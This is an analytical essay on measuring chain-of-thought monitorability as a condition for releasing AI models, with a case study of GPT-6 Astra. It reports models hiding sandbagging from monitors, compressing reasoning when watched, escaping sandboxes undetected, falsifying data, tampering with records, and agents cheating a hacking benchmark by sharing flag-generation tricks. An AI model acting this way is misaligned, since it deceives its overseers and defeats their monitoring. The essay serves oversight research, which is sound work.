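The episodes also have to be ones in which the model cheats. If it cheats in one run in 20, the reviewer needs about 4,000 runs to get 200 such episodes. OpenAI warns that as alignment improves, models may misbehave less in tests, leaving less to measure. The best-behaved models may therefore be the hardest to certify. For its process and outcome-property tests, OpenAI reports a result when there are at least three positive instances. That may be reasonable for research, but it would be a very low bar for a regulator, since a monitor that catches only half of all cheats has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three.

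Some tests also barely distinguish between models. In Van Deventer and colleagues' study, most models scored near the top on the physics test and on one about personalised advice, but near the bottom on Scruples, which measures whether a monitor can tell that a user's suggestion swayed the model's moral judgement. OpenAI also got very low scores on Scruples. An average over the whole suite could hide that a monitor can barely detect one kind of behaviour.

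### Filtering out the noise

The April release fixed a problem in the intervention tests. Some hints have no effect on the model, but with only 30 runs per condition, about half of these will seem to have a positive effect by chance. The original method kept all of those, so the monitor had to look for evidence of an influence that didn't exist. When it failed to find any, the model looked less monitorable than it was.

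One remedy is to keep a case only if the measured effect is large compared with its standard error. Guan and colleagues use a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors, a conventional threshold in statistics. But if researchers use the same runs to choose the cases and to score them, they introduce a new bias, because the cases that pass will include many in which luck inflated the effect, and the inflated figure then goes into the score.

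Their solution is to split the runs at random, using 18 of the 30 in each condition to decide whether the case counts and the other 12 to calculate the score. With 18 runs, a hint that raised the number of hinted answers from 4 to 8 would fail the cut-off, but an increase from 4 to 10 would pass. Because luck in the 18 runs has no bearing on the 12, the score isn't biased upwards. The developer of Beam uses a similar two-stage method.

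This changed one of OpenAI's results. The suite includes a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Late in a large training run, the score on this test appeared to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the prompt had encouraged. The model was mostly making ordinary mistakes. From about step 600 of the training onwards, fewer than 10% of the cases counted under the new method. OpenAI treats any intervention result below that level as too unreliable to report, so the apparent decline disappeared.

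A regulator using the old method could have penalised a developer for a decline that never happened. The new method avoids this false alarm by giving no result, which isn't evidence that the model stayed monitorable. A release criterion would therefore need a rule for missing results, such as requiring the developer to find new tasks on which the intervention works. Otherwise a developer could meet the criterion because its tests had stopped producing data.

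### Who is reading, and what can they see?

In OpenAI's experiments, the monitorability score depended on the monitor. OpenAI had many monitors read the work of one model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger monitors generally did better, and monitors that were reasoning models did better with more time to think. In a second experiment, extra thinking time helped more when the monitor could see the model's chain of thought than when it could see only the model's actions and answers.

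Monitoring can also use follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy", and gave the monitor the CoT that the model wrote in reply. This raised scores, especially for models that had done little reasoning the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the final answer, so the models' reasoning was apparently more candid than their answers.

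A regulator comparing models over time would have to keep the monitor, the questions and the evidence the same, because a better monitor can hide a decline in a model's monitorability. To find out whether oversight works in practice, the regulator would have to test the monitor that the developer runs. A sensible review would include both measurements. The regulator would also have to test the model at the reasoning settings that customers use, because OpenAI found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer.

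The need for the raw CoT also limits comparisons between developers' models. Beam's developer compared its model with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because that model exposes its full reasoning, and OpenAI chose the outside models in its own comparison for the same reason.

The limitations OpenAI lists for its evaluation suite include a lack of realism and the risk that a model notices it is being tested. If a model notices the test and behaves well, the reviewer learns nothing about whether a monitor would catch it misbehaving elsewhere.

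One way around this is a stress test, in which researchers openly tell the model to evade the monitor. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite two earlier studies that did this with tasks too hard for the models to solve without a chain of thought. The models struggled to evade the monitor while still doing the task. GPT-6 Astra did better at some kinds of evasion, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A stress test works even when the model knows it is being tested, but only if the model tries to evade the monitor, and a model that wanted to hide its abilities could let itself be caught.

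### Testing what a model could hide

Researchers also use three indirect measures of things that would make misconduct easier to hide. None of them shows whether a monitor catches misconduct.

**No-CoT capability** is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A tester measures it by turning the reasoning off, asking for immediate answers and recording how difficult the problems get before the model fails. If a model can plan a theft without writing the plan out, a CoT that shows no such plan is weak evidence that the model isn't planning one.

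It is difficult to get the model to do its best. Redwood Research notes that when a model fails to answer without a chain of thought, it's unclear whether it lacks the ability or just isn't trying hard. Testers can train the model on similar problems to draw out its ability, but too much training may teach it something new and too little may still let it sandbag. A regulator would need to standardise this step, and nobody has settled on how. Testers also get the result only after the developer has trained the model.

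**CoT controllability** is how far a model can shape its written reasoning when told to. A typical test asks the model to solve a problem while avoiding a certain word, reasoning in capital letters or ending every sentence with a set phrase. A model that can't do this would presumably also struggle to leave an incriminating plan out of its CoT. Simple rules can score many of these tasks, so the result depends much less on a monitor.

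A low score is less reassuring than it seems, because a small amount of training can raise it. In research published by METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four open models on 240 examples each to follow instructions about their reasoning. Their average score on a separate set of tests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, and the study did not show that the models became harder to monitor. But the result suggests that the models already had some of this ability, and that a developer could increase it by accident.

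Van Deventer and colleagues found an even easier way to raise the score. Two of the open models they studied began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when the instructions ruled it out, and then continued in their usual style. When the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 23% for the other. Also adding an example of the right format to the prompt raised it further, to 49% and 37%. So the test partly measures how a model habitually begins its reasoning, which has little to do with its ability to hide a plan halfway through.

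They also checked whether more controllable models were harder to monitor, with mixed results. On the physics test, models that were better at leaving words out tended to be less monitorable, as the theory predicts, with correlations of −0.55 and −0.37. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.) But models that were better at adding phrases or changing their style tended to be more monitorable, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.74. Other tests showed weaker or different patterns. Twelve models are too few to be conclusive, especially with several noisy scores, but an overall controllability score looks like a poor basis for a threshold. The researchers recommend separately reporting how well a model can leave things out.

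### Counting steps: opaque serial depth

The third proxy, opaque serial depth, comes from the model's design. It is the length of the longest sequential computation a model can carry out without writing anything people can read. It quantifies the necessity argument, that long reasoning has to pass through the CoT. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in March 2026.

The count covers only steps that have to happen one after another. A thousand multiplications that can happen at once count as one step. Adding up a list takes longer, because each addition combines only two numbers. Four numbers take two steps, since the computer can add them in two pairs and then add the two results. A list of *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

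Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two layers of four units and one output:

| Stage | Operations in sequence | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply (1), apply a simple function (1) | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply a simple function (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

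They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest, with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with 27 billion, at most 11,662. The true depths could be lower, because someone might find a shorter way to do the same computation. They also published a program that does the count in seconds, with results about 28% higher than the hand counts.

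*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from Redwood Research, refines the measure, mainly by adding a rule for what counts as readable. Roughly, text counts as readable if it is ordinary text of the kind the model first learned to imitate, and developers have not added new symbols or trained the model to use the text as a code for its internal numbers. The paper also lets each step include more computation. Under its rules, the smallest Gemma model has a depth of 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's figure.

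Redwood Research gives a shortcut for standard transformers:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the number of values the model keeps for each token, and context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Both logarithms are rounded up. The smallest Gemma model has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context length of 32,768 tokens. This gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is close to the careful count.

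The measure is most useful for spotting big changes in design. If a developer made this model run all its layers ten times before writing each token (a looped transformer), its depth would rise to nearly 20,000. If the model instead fed its internal numbers back into itself for 1,000 steps before writing anything, its depth would be about two million. By comparison, Redwood Research found no open model with an ordinary CoT that had a depth above 17,000, and it estimates that depth under the usual design doubles only every three to four years.

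This makes opaque serial depth attractive to a regulator. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on a monitor, test tasks or the model's behavior. But a reviewer needs to know the design, which most leading companies keep secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders can't check this, and a doubling of depth would equal several years of ordinary growth. Redwood Research suggests that developers with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, and calculate both the same way.

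But the measure has serious gaps. A model whose CoT had turned into gibberish during training would keep the same depth, because Redwood Research deliberately ignores most of what happens after a model's initial training. A group of agents that already reasoned in internal numbers could start passing those numbers to one another with little change in their total depth. The measure can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually large depth, mostly because it repeats a simple balancing calculation many times in each of its 61 layers. That calculation adds 12,200 steps but handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain a hidden plan. Redwood Research accepts that this is a flaw in its definition.

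Low depth doesn't guarantee monitorability either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model needed its CoT to reach the answer, but the CoT didn't reveal a key influence on that answer.

### What could a test certify today?

The table compares the measures on four points that would matter to a regulator.

| Measure | Depends on the monitor? | Needs the raw CoT? | Depends on the choice of tasks? | Could a model distort it by noticing the test? |
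|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suite | Yes | Yes, for the CoT scores | Yes | Yes, by behaving better than usual |
| Stress tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by not trying to evade |
| No-CoT capability | No | Only to check that the model wrote no reasoning | Yes | Yes, by underperforming |
| CoT controllability | Very little | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ignoring the instructions |
| Opaque serial depth | No | No, but it needs the design | No | No |

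OpenAI chose the tasks in its suite, and a regulator might not want to rely on a developer's choices. This is fairly easy to fix, because the three kinds of test are general methods and a government body could commission private tasks for each. With enough money and authority, a regulator could also choose a reference monitor and secure access to the raw CoT. Evaluation awareness is much harder to address, because a tester can't be sure whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

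A tester with the right access could already certify a narrow claim, such as "on staged coding tasks of this kind, this monitor catches between 86% and 94% of cheats and wrongly flags no more than 1% of honest runs". The tester could also show that one model is much less monitorable than another under the same conditions. An inspector who knew a model's design could confirm that it has no way to do very long reasoning outside the text.

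No current test can establish that a monitor would catch a capable model that was really trying to hide something, or misconduct that nobody thought to stage. Detecting small declines in monitorability also takes thousands of examples. A bad result is therefore easier to act on than a good one. If a monitor misses a third of the cheats in simple staged tasks, there is little reason to expect it to do better against subtler ones. A monitor that catches nearly all the simple cheats may still miss the subtler ones.

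## Are frontier models becoming harder to monitor?

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model it had deployed widely. In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. The table gives some of the results, including two from tests that UK AISI ran.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
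|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a warning during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Obeys instructions about how to write its CoT (OpenAI's test) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
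| Obeys instructions about how to write its CoT (UK AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of the maths problems it can solve without a CoT (UK AISI's test) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Monitor catches deliberate underperformance that the model was told to hide | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

UK AISI rates each maths problem by how long a strong student would need to solve it. Astra's result of 30.9 minutes means that it can solve about half of the problems with that rating without writing out any reasoning.

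### Astra writes less for a monitor to read

OpenAI ran its usual monitorability suite on both models without asking either to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor. In some runs it read only the chain of thought, in others only the actions and final answers, and in others everything.

When the monitor had access to only the CoT, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it had access to everything, which is how OpenAI monitors the model in practice. When it had only actions and answers, it did better on Astra.

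Most of the gap in the CoT scores arose because Astra's CoTs at the medium reasoning setting are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests. It remained in two others, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the CoT gave a reason that appeared unrelated to the change. This kind of unfaithful reasoning does make a model harder to monitor.

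The better scores for monitoring actions are only partly good news. In two tests, Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. But in a sabotage test, Astra and Sol leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them. Some of the other gains arose because Sol confused the monitor.

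UK AISI also read some of Astra's raw reasoning and could generally follow it, but found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear. It found preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in a long task.

### What Astra can hide when told to

OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, telling Astra that a monitor was watching or instructing it to evade the monitor. Much of the concern about Astra comes from these tests.

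Six months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and that reasoning models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought (CoTs). Longer CoTs are harder to control, so in the system card OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed instructions about its CoT in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

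In one example, OpenAI asked Sol and Astra a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. Sol's CoT went straight to a possible answer. Astra's CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk, a mug by the window and dust in the air, and Astra then answered correctly. It could do this because it didn't need the CoT to find the answer. The combination of CoT controllability and no-CoT capability is therefore more worrying than either alone, and OpenAI found that the two had risen together.

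Astra was also much better than Sol at hiding sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both cut their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the CoT caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the knowledge test, even when OpenAI hadn't asked them to hide it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model trying to sandbag covertly. This gives regulators less reason to trust capability tests as well as monitorability tests.

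Monitors were much better at catching sabotage when they could see the model's actions. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to secretly interfere with its own systems, Astra often got past a monitor that read only the CoT, but almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw everything. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and sometimes didn't give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team immediately.

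The necessity argument also held up. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that it could solve only by reasoning at length, and told it to work on them secretly while doing an unrelated coding task. A monitor that saw everything caught it every time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide long reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misconduct that takes little reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring, but Astra can do far more without written reasoning than Sol could.

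OpenAI notes that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A model that can hide a plan when instructed to may never do so on its own. But Astra's scores also fell in the ordinary suite, which included no such instruction. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack an off-limits system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, without asking it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. The monitor caught every attack when OpenAI didn't mention it.

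Astra could also lower its own monitorability score. When OpenAI prompted it to be less monitorable, a monitor caught less of its cheating, but prompting it to be more monitorable did not help the monitor catch more. A model could still mislead a reviewer without inflating its score, by reasoning normally during the test and writing down less of its reasoning afterwards.

UK AISI's conclusions were more cautious. It found that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra does so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent. It also warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high if some of the maths problems had appeared in Astra's training data.

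### How much better Astra behaves

The improvements in behaviour are large. For the test with warnings, OpenAI put each model in a work task just after the model had hit a barrier, such as a message denying access, and checked whether it tried to get around the barrier. OpenAI built the test after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have practised on it. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

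The Hugging Face incident prompted the hacking test. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a public hacking benchmark and planted an easier target on a system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time.

In the simulated office work, the gap narrows when the models have the instructions customers get by default, which tell the models when to ask for approval. The rates are then 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

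The fall in serious flags, from 73 to 34, is weaker evidence of improvement. OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour in those coding tasks by judging the CoT, and Astra's CoT is harder to monitor, so some of the fall could be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. The office and hacking tests are less affected because they measure what the model did.

Evaluation awareness is a problem for all of these results. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can only exclude tasks in which a model writes down its suspicion.

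Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found a similar pattern. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But in 41% to 51% of runs across Apollo's tests, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

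UK AISI found that Astra still misbehaved in some circumstances. UK AISI tested the model on difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this affected the model's actions.

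OpenAI released Astra because it considers alignment the main protection against misbehaviour, and monitoring an extra layer. This is a reasonable position if the behaviour tests are accurate. But a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, and monitoring in ordinary use is one of the main ways to check for this. A fall in monitorability therefore makes good behaviour harder to confirm. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including for customers. It also said it would not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

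### Recurrent depth, step by step

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. The report alarmed safety researchers because it suggested that this design could hide some or all of a model's reasoning.

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, explains this using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model:

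1. The model converts the text into numbers and passes them through its 22 layers.
2. It feeds the output of layer 22 back into layer 1 and runs the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
3. After 44 steps through its layers, it produces the next token.

This design saves memory because the model stores the weights of only 22 layers, although it does about as much computation as a model with 44. Its developers found that a third pass improved it slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro model runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 steps.

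Looping matters for monitoring because it lets a result from the top of the stack return to the bottom without the model writing it out, which weakens the necessity argument.

However, looped transformers can do only a limited amount of hidden reasoning. Older recurrent neural networks carried an internal state from each word to the next, so hidden reasoning could build up over a whole text. A looped transformer repeats its layers for one token at a time and passes information between tokens as an ordinary transformer does. The amount of hidden computation per token depends on the number of loops.

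### The dispute over Astra's design

A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that CoT monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post written before the release, collects the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth with little or no retraining, whether its hidden reasoning had improved faster than the existing trend, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth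 in future models. His colleague Buck Shlegeris was among those who worried that OpenAI had started a race towards models with ever more loops.

The worry that developers could easily increase looping is reasonable, because adding loops is easier than adding ordinary depth. Developers have to train a bigger model to make an ordinary transformer deeper. A looped model can sometimes run more loops in use than it did for most of its training. The research model Huginn trained on up to 32 loops and could use 64.

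But more loops don't always help. According to the post, some models get worse when run for more loops than they were trained on, and Loopie, the largest published looped model, uses only two. This part of the post is weak evidence, since its author had an AI model summarise the research and hadn't read most of it. Still, it is consistent with what Nanbeige's developers found, and it suggests that models with hundreds of loops may not be practical soon.

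A factor of two in depth may not be reassuring, because it could mean a much larger factor in hidden reasoning. The post cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the difficulty of the problems it can solve without a CoT. On that estimate, doubling the layers would make the time horizon about six times as long. Astra's is nearly nine times as long as Sol's. The comparison is rough, because the post's author isn't confident in the 1.3 figure and expects loops to add less than separate layers do. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not Sol, whose depth outsiders don't know.

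Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that limits on depth offer much protection. He consulted experts in circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies what computations of limited depth can do. They had so far agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule out much, and Irving called a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". An estimate by Joey Yudelson suggests that depth limits do offer some protection, because a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a standard sabotage test.

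Raschka notes that OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra uses looping, though he thinks it very likely does. Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model that simply had more ordinary layers. Raschka's main point is that looping doesn't by itself shorten or suppress a model's written reasoning, as summarised in 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of his article, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Better models write less because they make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less. For example, he says, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to do about as well, but nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

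This fits OpenAI's finding that much of Astra's gap closes when the CoTs are equally long. But a shorter CoT gives a monitor less to read, whatever the reason it is short. Making fewer mistakes also doesn't explain why Astra wrote less when it learned that a monitor was reading.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its CoT. That statement doesn't cover Astra's greater ability to reason without a CoT. Looping could plausibly have contributed to that ability, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing the design.

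### Other developers' models

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. The paper assessed how pre-release auditing, monitoring of models in use and incident investigation were likely to change. It drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, as well as published research and the team's own analysis.

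In a personal summary of the report, its lead author, Taylor, called oversight at that point still "pretty decent". When models deliberately did something bad, people could usually catch them by reading their chain of thought or because the models admitted it. But Taylor suspected that overseers were on "easy-mode" compared with what might come, and thought rising capability was the main problem.

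Seven months later, Taylor and colleagues reported that some properties that support monitorability were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their findings, Astra could solve, without writing anything down, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model had managed more than about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when UK AISI told them to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

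It also asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that UK AISI calls DERWENT, without naming its developer.

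UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up only about 16% of all runs. The refusals also complicate the comparison with earlier models, because Mythos 5.2 may have refused some kinds of task more than others. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

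This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions are easier to monitor than Sol's, most likely because the tests measured different things. OpenAI mostly tested models that weren't trying to hide anything, while UK AISI measured how often models could escape without raising an alarm. A model's actions may become easier to monitor in ordinary use even as the model gets better at avoiding detection when it tries.

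Other developers have noticed similar changes. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and Argon wrote in one test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own work and to weaken monitoring of internal tasks. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it.

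The decline therefore extends beyond one company, though the evidence is uneven, since the large jump in capability without chain-of-thought reasoning comes from a single model. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or requires a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### Decline that comes with capability

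The reason monitorability is falling matters when writing a release criterion, because it is much easier to forbid a training method or a design than to forbid models from becoming more capable.

The most direct evidence is a November 2026 OpenAI study of how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability: pretraining (the initial training on text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data generated by other models. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the CoT. The researchers acknowledged that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

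They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining consists largely of reducing it.

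Late in November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If he is right that perplexity is a good measure of a model's general intelligence, then whatever lets models reason without writing out a chain of thought is close to what developers most want to improve. The two would therefore be hard to separate, and a rule against the first would amount to a limit on capability.

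draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that better perplexity reliably increases what models can do without a CoT, and that changes in architecture can increase it further. The post calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation of this kind doesn't show exactly what causes the improvement. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be bigger, and bigger models usually have more layers. But for a regulator the distinction may not matter much, since developers tend to improve perplexity and size together.

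Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its CoT rose during this stage of training, which had not happened with earlier models, and it doesn't yet know why. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so banning it would mean banning reasoning models. If a particular feature of Astra's training turns out to be responsible, a developer could change it, and a rule could require that. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in future models.

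### Decline that developers could avoid

The clearest avoidable cause of reduced monitorability is grading the CoT during reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good. OpenAI has a policy against this but accidentally did it while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in those models' monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this training pressure would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

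A rule against grading the CoT would be easier to write than to enforce. OpenAI broke its own policy by accident, so a company might sincerely say it had complied and be wrong. An inspector would need to see the training records. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the decline in Astra's monitorability if OpenAI is right that direct grading did not contribute significantly to it.

Several other causes are at least partly within a developer's control:

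| Cause | Likely effect | What a rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | More reasoning without a CoT | Little, without limiting capability |
| Reinforcement learning | More control over the CoT | Restrict particular methods, if researchers can identify the harmful ones |
| Model-generated training data | More control over the CoT | Restrict which data developers use |
| Grading the CoT | Reasoning written to please the grader | Forbid it and inspect training records |
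| Many recurrent loops | More reasoning without a CoT | Limit opaque serial depth |
| Missing summaries of reasoning | Less for outside monitors to read | Require developers to provide them |

UK AISI intended to monitor Astra's reasoning through the summaries that OpenAI provides to customers, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. This is a problem with the product, which OpenAI could presumably fix without changing the model.

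CoTs are short partly because more capable models need to write less, but developers can lengthen them by raising a model's reasoning setting, which takes more computation. This would often make the model easier to monitor. In one of OpenAI's sandbox tests, Astra was worse at evading a CoT monitor at higher settings, apparently because the extra reasoning gave it more chances to mention what it was doing. But a rule requiring high settings would not always work. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its CoT, some of its successful attacks at the highest settings contained no written reasoning.

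## Why make monitorability a condition of release?

Any rule on monitorability would burden developers, so it needs a better justification than the fact that monitorability is falling. Supporters give four reasons for a rule. Reviewers need readable reasoning to interpret their other tests. Investigators need it after something goes wrong, and so does anyone who has to assign blame. Developers who want to preserve monitorability may feel unable to unless their rivals do too.

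### Making sense of a good test result

Some people who make the argument about evidence work for AI developers. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* begins with the claim that insight into how AI systems make decisions "may be required to safely deploy" more capable agents.

A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and badly elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues note that the model's chain of thought (CoT) may reveal more than its test behaviour, because training that rewards only the final answer has little direct effect on the CoT. The CoT can therefore show an intention to misbehave, or other things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

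A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. The model passes every test, which tells the reviewer nothing, because it would have passed either way. The reviewer then has a monitor read the reasoning, and the monitor finds no sign that the model is putting on a show. If the monitor would catch such a model 90% of the time, and never wrongly accuses a sincere one, the chance that the good behaviour is a show falls to

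(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

If the monitor would catch it only 30% of the time, the chance is still

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

A clean transcript can be very reassuring or barely reassuring, depending on how likely reviewers were to catch a problem if there was one. Without some idea of that catch rate, they can't tell how much it means to find nothing. This is a good reason to require a measurement of monitorability as well as letting reviewers read the reasoning.

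But the catch rate comes from staged tests, and a model that behaves well only for evaluators may also avoid writing down its motives. GPT-6 Astra wrote less when it knew a monitor was reading. The true catch rate for the models that matter most could therefore be well below the measured one. So the argument gives reviewers a solid reason to distrust good results from a model that is hard to monitor, but a weaker reason to trust them when the model seems easy to monitor.

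### What the Hugging Face logs revealed

The Hugging Face incident began with a test whose score could have been misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the specified way.

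Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that the system they used to install software was shared, and that they could leave messages for one another in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed:

- **8 July:** An agent set up the main message board. Within hours, other agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without hacking the target.
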